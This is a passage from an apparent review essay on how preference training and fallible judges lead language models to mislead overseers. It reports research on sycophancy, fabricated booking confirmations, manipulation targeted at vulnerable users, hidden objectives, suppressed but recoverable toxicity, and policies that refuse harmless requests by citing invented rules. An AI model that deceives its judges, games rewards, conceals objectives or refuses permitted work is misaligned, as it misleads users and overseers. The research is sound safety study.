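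This does not work in every case, even with a judge who learns quickly. When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, hiding looks better than skipping at every value of h, so each round of training favours hiding over skipping however the judge has revised h. This is consistent with the result about the fully informed judge, because that judge rates each policy using beliefs formed about that policy, whereas the judge in a round of training rates every log using whatever they believe at the time.

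The judge also needs evidence to learn from. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a human overseer who corrects a mistaken belief by watching outcomes. In its example, a warehouse operator sees a toppled stack on a dashboard and learns that a robot's fast retrievals tend to drop loads. This correction depends on outcomes that reveal what the operator doesn't know. Discarding an error message hides the fault until someone tries to use CUDA, and by then the judge has already given the rating.

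There is some evidence that labellers' beliefs can be changed. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affected which behaviour they preferred, and priming could shift those preferences. This bears only indirectly on h, because believing that an agent is clumsy is different from suspecting that it hides failures. If suspicion works the same way, though, a developer could raise it just by warning labellers about silent logs, at the risk of getting verbose logs instead.

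Li and colleagues replace the fixed judge with one that adapts. A monitor reads the whole run and writes accusations, a verifier checks them, and each accusation that holds up lowers the policy's reward. Training updates the monitor faster than the policy to keep up with new ways of hiding. If the verifier is perfect and an honest policy is among the best, they prove that honesty is the only stable outcome once the expected penalty exceeds the extra reward that scoring errors give the dishonest policy. For CUDA with h = 0.5, the expected penalty must be more than 1.5 points per attempt, or more than 3 points per hidden failure if the monitor catches them all. The result still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, within limits. But the monitor has access to the whole run, which the original judge lacked. Wang and colleagues warn that policies also adapt to better oversight, so the same pressure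 may reappear in a form the new judge misses.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training only on tasks where the judge can check everything cannot guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback contains no mistakes. A model that reports what it believes and a model that predicts what the judge would accept give the same answers wherever the judge is right, so feedback on their behaviour cannot distinguish them. They give different answers later, on questions where the judge would be wrong. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce a model that predicts what the judge would accept.

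## Do models trained on human approval learn to mislead people?

In practice, hiding a fault increases reward only if the policy finds a misleading answer and people believe it. The theory assumes both. Researchers have tested these assumptions using approval from paid annotators and from users, and the evidence is stronger for users.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for it. The assistants praised an argument more warmly if the user claimed to like it. They often backed down when the user objected to a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Even a tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy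 by up to 27%.

All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 assessed each pair of answers on 23 features, including politeness, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held constant. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised the chance, so the important question is which of the two people prefer when they conflict.

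The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared three replies: a flat correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing agreement. They picked the agreeing reply from 4,096 samples by reward-model score to make it as persuasive as they could. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored it higher than the flat correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to pick the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

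The 95% overstates the problem, because the flat correction gave no details and lost to the best of thousands of replies. The 45% is more informative, but Sharma and colleagues graded difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave to each misconception being true. The hardest misconceptions are therefore those that this family of models tends to get wrong, and the reward model's errors may reflect missing knowledge rather than a preference for agreement. A few of the misconceptions are closer to opinions, such as the claim that the Weight Watchers programme is "sensible and long-standing". The reason makes little difference to training, since the policy gets the same reward either way.

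Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. Best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three forms that the researchers measured. They also instructed a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to choose the best of 4,096 samples. The reward model favoured the truth, but only weakly. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the
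choice was made by a judge that always favoured the truth.

Agreement is often the right response, so counting agreeable answers doesn't distinguish warranted agreement from unwarranted agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far the answer endorsed it. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

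When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, however, the gap was 23.4 points on Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which may be why they reward agreement more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say annotators generally prefer flattery. But they did not train a model on these datasets, and a preference that is weak on average can still have a large effect once training selects for it.

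### Wrong answers that people accept

None of this shows that training makes errors harder for people to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The readers were 35 native English speakers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and the programmers were 10 students with Python experience. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts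 and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers determined the right answers in the reading task from the verdicts of readers without a time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and once with a more general one trained on Arena votes. In programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

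| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming, which the paper's abstract reports as percentages. In relative terms, both rises are about 60%. Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they do not depend on which questions each version failed. When the model had been trained with the task-specific reward model, readers judged its answers less accurately than chance.

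Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the results. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, not just for a few gullible people.

Training changed the answers themselves. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. For one problem, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full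 set but failed the evaluator's first test, so the evaluator accepted the worse program. This is a clear case of concealment as defined earlier.

In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. Such probes had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them on cue, but on this model the probe did little better than chance.

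### What the reward model could not see

Wen and colleagues presented these results as a product of standard training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that. They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copy of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time, so they inspected the original code.

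They found that neither reward model for the reading task had access to the passage during training. Each scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage. The code also cut each passage the policy received to 482 tokens. GPT-4o compared the cut passages with the full ones and judged that about 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question. In most cases, then, the policy could only guess the answer, and could improve its score only by arguing more persuasively.

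Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model. The score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, the score and accuracy both rose during training, with accuracy going from below 50% to about 70%.

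This is strong evidence against the original reading result as a description of normal practice, but the researchers corrected only one of the three set-ups and made several changes at once. They attribute the fall in accuracy entirely to the missing text. However, when they left the text out again in a control run with the new model and instructions, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall, so the missing text is not the whole explanation. It is still a serious fault, because a score that rises while accuracy stays at chance counts as over-optimisation under the looser definition.

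They also ran no human study. A model that is right 70% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody has measured whether people accept them more often than they accepted the untrained model's wrong answers.

The programming result is less open to criticism. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped program length, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. A more basic reservation is that the reward was based on the evaluators' habit of running a few easy tests, so a model trained on it will tend to write programs that pass the evaluators' tests too.

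Wen and colleagues reply that they used flawed supervision on purpose, to find out what happens when the judge is fallible. They neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They argue that a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for people with little time, who cannot check a long article either. They add that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs. Their critics answer that the paper never explained these choices. An appendix table lists the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but a reader could easily miss what that implies. The critics also point out that the judges in the earlier research had aids the reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

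Both sides have a point, because they are defending different claims. The reading experiment supports a narrow claim, that if the reward cannot detect errors, training can produce answers whose errors people also miss. The result could have been different, because the evaluators had the passage and the reward model did not, so arguments that scored well with the reward model might well have failed to convince them. The narrow claim covers the hospital summary, where the judge never reaches page 31. The experiment does not establish that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, since a competent developer would normally give the reward model the text it needs. It also provides little evidence about how often real training resembles the hospital case.

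### When users supply the reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can reward misleading people, and they consider user feedback the more dangerous source. Carroll had already studied user feedback with Williams and other colleagues in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used language models to simulate users and a training method that learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, the form in which companies usually get user feedback.

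In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The assistant tended to get a thumbs-down when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, which is deceptive inflation, as in the CUDA example. Sometimes it instead cast doubt on the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

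Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The false confirmations stopped, but the assistant talked users out of booking instead, which is harder to notice. Adding ordinary safety data did not help much either, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

Other simulated users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. Most real people would not do this, so the researchers reduced the share of such users to 2%. The assistant learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sound advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. To catch this, a developer would have had to examine conversations with vulnerable users like those in training.

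A model trained on feedback from its users has more scope to tailor its tricks to the person judging it than one trained on ratings from paid annotators, because users reveal information about themselves as they talk. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

A model that adapts its responses to its judge comes closer to manipulation than one that adds a reassuring clause to a summary. When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning, it showed a willingness to deceive users, nearly always supposedly for their own good. This is not conclusive evidence of intent. Training had rewarded different responses after different kinds of description, which is enough to produce the behaviour, and written reasoning can be a justification that plays no part in the choice. The experiment's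 weakness is that its users were artificial and the researchers designed their feedback to be exploitable. It shows that training leads a model to find such users if they exist, but it does not measure how many do.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, asked whether a model trained to please still knows the truth. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. A shopping assistant had information about products of which the customer could see only the price, and the customer wanted a particular feature. The researchers recorded how often the assistant told the customer that the cheapest product had it:

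| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training for user satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. The figure would be 33% for an assistant that always claimed the feature was present, so the customer learns almost nothing from a positive claim made after training.

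The researchers also put the same facts to the model as multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave each answer as its belief. Its claims had changed far more than its beliefs, so it was failing to report what its information supported more than it was confused about the products. They summarise the change in an index, 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it asserts it. The index rose by 0.285 on a scale from 0 to 1.

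Some of the new answers were literally true but misleading, like the clause about patient safety in the hospital summary. Liang and colleagues use the established term "paltering" for this. Paltering became more frequent, and the harm to customers' choices associated with each instance nearly doubled. These findings are less certain than those in the table, because an AI judge decided what counted as paltering, and people asked to label such rhetoric agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance.

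Competition for an audience can create the same pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Simulated audience members chose between pairs of messages without seeing the facts behind them, and the models were trained on the winners. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but misleading or harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure.

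The paper's headline figures make the effect look bigger than it was. The reported 188.6% rise in social media disinformation was from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, and the other model's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3% gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

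El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The persuasion therefore carried over from simulated customers to real people. Since so few of the pitches misrepresented the product, most of the improvement probably came from better writing, with deception as a small by-product.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows the effect of user feedback in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

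The update added the reward built on users' clicks and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the causes, so the new reward probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven.

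The good results from the user trial were weak evidence because such trials measure, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the new reward was also based on. The automated evaluations looked good too. They included tests of the model's behaviour, but no test required for release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the trial users' reactions more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

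This failure differed from the invented booking. The users could read everything the model wrote, but they could not easily judge in the moment whether agreement was good for them.

### Separating the causes in newer models

OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account what each change did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied them separately, starting with the judge. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model against an AI judge that followed a written rubric. Each rubric stressed either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. Another AI had written the rubrics without any mention of sycophancy, but the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

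Stressing any of the 20 values led to more unwarranted agreement than stressing its opposite, and the average gap grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Twenty values picked at random produced gaps in both directions, so the danger comes from particular rubrics rather than from AI judges in general.

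They then tested whether giving a model information about its user makes it more sycophantic, as OpenAI suspected it does in some cases. They tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised unwarranted agreement in every model, by 7 points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Models also gave in more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement. Without a profile, they did so in 34% of cases, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it.

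The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these rates do not carry over directly to real conversations, but the models differed widely. The profile raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without any profile, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so making a model into an assistant does not inevitably produce a high rate.

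## Does preference training remove unwanted content or only stop it showing?

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training changed the assistant's claims far more than its beliefs. Something similar may happen when developers train a model to give clean answers instead of offensive ones. The model may lose the ability to write the offensive version, or keep it but stop using it on ordinary prompts. A clean answer misleads nobody, but if the ability remains, an unusual prompt or further training could bring the content back. Ordinary outputs look the same either way, so researchers have examined the network itself.

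### Toxic language after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) and a version of Llama 2 (7 billion) in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe is a direction in the space of the network's internal states, and the further a state lies along it, the more likely the text is to be toxic. It classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

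Next they looked for the parts of the network that push in this direction. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is. The researchers picked the 128 neurons whose vectors were closest to the toxic direction. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely to come next. When they subtracted just one of these vectors while GPT-2 was generating text, the model's average score on an automated toxicity rating fell from 0.453 to 0.305.

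The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs, each continuing a Wikipedia sentence in two ways, one ordinary and one steered towards toxicity. Training levelled off after about 6,700 pairs. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208 in GPT-2 and from 0.359 to 0.138 in Llama 2.

The toxic vectors were still there. Throughout both networks, the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic neurons had become less active. In GPT-2, tiny changes to many earlier neurons added up to a consistent shift in the internal state, which kept it out of the region where the toxic neurons switch on. Llama 2 has gates that control how much each neuron contributes, and training had turned down the gates on the toxic ones.

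Nearly unchanged weights are weak evidence that an ability survives, since those tiny changes were enough to halve toxicity. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence by restoring the toxicity with a small intervention. GPT-2 became as toxic as it had been before DPO, while Llama 2 regained about half of the toxicity it had lost. The researchers suspect that the weight changes were small and spread out because DPO penalises drift from the reference policy, but they did not test this by training a model without that penalty.

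### A few neurons or all of them

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) accept that the toxic neurons survive DPO, but argue that quieting them explains only part of the drop in toxicity. In models that had not been through DPO, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity levels. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

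The rest of the effect came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons now pushed less in the toxic direction and the others pushed more, which left a net reduction. When the researchers copied over only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and 85% to 94% as far in the other two, which is not surprising because they had selected every neuron whose change helped. In a better test, they started from the original Llama model and adjusted 55% of its neurons by 1% each, away from toxicity. The toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as under DPO, but the text matched real Wikipedia articles less well.

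The dispute is therefore about where the suppression happens. Yang and colleagues also think that DPO leaves harmful abilities "merely thinly masked", and that small disruptions almost anywhere in the network could expose them. They inferred this from the pattern of changes and did not test it.

Raina and colleagues (2025) go further in *D-STEER*. They argue that DPO works much like adding a few fixed directions to the model's internal state, and that it teaches models "how to act aligned, not what to believe". Their mathematics is only a local approximation. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the formula holds exactly only at the first word where two answers differ, and that it does not imply that different examples share a direction. Even if the internal change is simple, the model's beliefs may still have changed, because beliefs may have simple representations too.

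*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), by Du, Li and colleagues, provides more direct evidence on beliefs. It compares models of up to 9 billion parameters before and after all the training that turns them into assistants, using plain statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France." The networks stored such facts in almost the same places after training, and the direction that separates true statements from false ones changed little. The direction associated with refusing harmful requests did change. This fits the idea that training alters behaviour more than knowledge, but the training included learning to imitate good answers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

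DPO may also differ from RLHF in this respect. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that, in models with at most 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made internal activity stronger and more varied, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects.

### Stronger pressure and deliberate erasure

Evidence from a larger commercial model suggests that whether preference training removes content or only hides it depends on how strong the training is. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on preferences that favoured one perspective over another. At every training strength, the model almost entirely stopped giving the less favoured view by default. With mild training, its scores for recognising that view and for giving it when the prompt called for it stayed above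 80%. With strong training, they fell below 25%.

Preference training can make content hard to reach, even for someone who asks for it, without removing it. GPT-2's toxic vectors remained intact after training, but prompts that used to trigger them mostly no longer did.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, tried to remove the content itself. Their method, REPO, trains a small classifier to tell from the internal state whether a passage is toxic or clean, and at the same time trains the language model to make the two indistinguishable. A penalty keeps its behaviour on clean text close to the original. They then ran several tests designed to recover the toxic behaviour. The table gives toxicity scores on a standard set of provocative prompts:

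| Model and method | Before training | After training | After the most successful recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

Erasure was much more durable than DPO on GPT-2, but only slightly more durable on Gemma, where DPO also held up fairly well. DPO's suppression therefore isn't always as fragile as it was on GPT-2. How well erasure works also depends on the classifier. In GPT-2 Small, a simple classifier left toxicity at 0.240 and a slightly more complex one brought it down to 0.191, presumably because the simple one had missed some of the difference between toxic and clean text. An even better classifier might find more of that difference.

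### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Preference training can also bring out the content it was meant to suppress. DPO can widen the gap between the preferred and rejected answers while making both less likely, which is the likelihood displacement described earlier. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied where the lost probability goes. They call displacement benign if the probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

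Suppose a model can meet a dangerous request with one of two refusals or with a harmful answer, and the training data prefer the first refusal to the second. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers:

| | Before DPO | Result 1 | Result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred refusal | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| Rejected refusal | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| Harmful answer | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| DPO loss, β = 1 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

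In both results, the preferred refusal goes from 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one to 10 times as likely. This eightfold rise gives a loss of −log(8/9), or 0.12, which the harmful answer doesn't affect.

The result of training depends on how the network represents the answers. In a simplified version of Razin and colleagues' analysis, each word has a vector, and the word's score is the dot product of that vector and the network's internal state. Training moves the internal state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

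One experiment trained models to prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose each word's vector is a single number for how affirmative the word is: 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the model's hidden state in the affirmative direction. Moving it one unit adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from "No" and 3 from "Never". A model that began with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others would now have about 75% on "Yes" and 25% on "No". The loss has fallen because "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", but the model's most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes".

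In the real experiment, the probability of "No" in a model with 1 billion parameters fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, while the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but this was benign because variants such as a lower-case "yes" replaced it. Each run used a single prompt and one-word answers, so displacement doesn't require long answers or conflicting examples, contrary to some earlier explanations.

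The researchers then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and refusals were labelled as preferred over harmful answers. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of pairs, and the researchers used another model to choose between them. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests had dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. It fell by similar amounts on new requests. The loss improved while the refusal rate fell, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop.

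To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the internal states over the words of each answer, giving s⁺ for the preferred answer and s⁻ for the rejected one. They then compute

s⁺ · s⁻ − |s⁺|²

A high value means the network represents the two answers similarly. On a public preference dataset, training on groups of pairs with higher values always displaced more probability, while similarity in wording was a poor predictor. When the researchers kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted values, DPO increased refusals as intended. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

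DPO does not always reduce refusals. In the comparisons in *Suan* (2026), it was among the best methods at preventing harmful answers, though it also made models refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. The toxicity experiments also worked as intended, perhaps because every pair contained one clean continuation and one toxic one. Catastrophic displacement is a particular risk when the two answers in a pair are very similar, which becomes common once a model already behaves well. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats displacement as a critical problem for DPO and related methods.

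### A model trained not to admit its objective

If training can leave unwanted tendencies in place, developers need ways to find them. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could be done by building a model with a hidden objective and having four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first learned from artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring answers higher when they recommended films. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and not to admit doing so. Concealment was part of the objective because the documents described reward models as giving very low scores to answers that acknowledged such flaws.

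The researchers put the objective there on purpose, so the experiment tests whether an audit can detect such an objective. It does not show how often ordinary training produces one.

Besides questioning the model directly, Marks and colleagues had it write the user's side of a conversation or continue a third-person description of an assistant. The text it wrote as the user revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, compared with 11.4% for the third-person descriptions.

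Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO in place of reinforcement learning. DPO made it exploit the biases more, including five that the researchers had left out of the DPO data. An automated questioner could still get it to explain what it was doing afterwards. They then applied DPO again, on pairs in which the preferred answer hid the objective. Admissions dropped almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret, and the two indirect methods also stopped working.

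The model still exploited the biases as much as before, so this round of training had changed only whether it admitted them. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, and found one that became active on the words where the model was exploiting a bias. The same feature had been active on the documents describing the biases.

This is more encouraging than the result of Wen and colleagues, whose probe did little better than chance at detecting misleading programs. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in the original Llama model the feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical topics. They did not run a new contest between teams, so they do not know whether an auditor who came across the feature would have recognised what it meant.

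## Can a judge kept out of training detect the problem?

Sheshadri and colleagues found traces of the hidden objective inside their model because they knew what to look for. Developers usually don't, so the most common test for over-optimisation compares scores instead. A held-out judge, which played no part in training the policy, also scores the answers, and the developer checks whether its scores rise along with the training scores.

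### How the test works

The developer sets some prompts aside and chooses a second judge to hold out of training, preferably a stronger model from a different company. Every 20 training steps or so, the developer saves a copy of the policy, has it answer the reserved prompts and gets both judges to score the answers. Training continues while both scores rise. If the training judge's score keeps rising but the held-out judge's score levels off or falls, the policy has probably begun to exploit the training judge. The developer then goes back to the copy that the held-out judge scored highest.

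With a rubric, the developer can compare the judges criterion by criterion. Yang and colleagues tracked the share of criteria that the training judge marked as met but the held-out judge rejected. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked only at criteria the policy had just begun to satisfy, since these are what training is teaching it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as a held-out panel. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger training judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

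The test assumes that the held-out judge does not share the training judge's blind spots. Suppose each judge's average score is the sum of the true quality q, an error s that both judges make, and an error peculiar to that judge:

training judge's score = q + s + t

held-out judge's score = q + s + h

The gap between the two curves is t − h, the training judge's own error minus the held-out judge's. It widens when training exploits an error that only the training judge makes, but any error the judges share cancels out. For example, two judges who both stop reading the hospital report at page 10 might both reward the reassuring clause about patient safety. If quality falls by 5 points while the shared error grows by 12, both curves rise by 7 and the run looks like a success.

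### Refusals that scored full marks

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller judges, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, to reproduce the scores. Some of these judges gave a score straight away. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO.

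Most policies trained with ordinary judges reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. Larger training judges delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the two curves rose together, which made these the successful runs by the standard test. The gold judge's score climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

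The researchers then read about 100 answers from one policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it consistently refused harmless requests. It cited an invented rule that prohibited exactly what the user wanted, then added text praising the refusal as correct. It refused a request for an essay on good habits in this way, and the gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the answer a 9. The judge's instructions were already to mark down answers crafted to win high scores, and rewording them to target this trick did not help.

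A different judge was fooled too. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which an AI judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. The researchers tested this policy and another that they had trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | 92.4% | 86.8% |
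| Llama 8B, trained on pairwise verdicts | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on single scores | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

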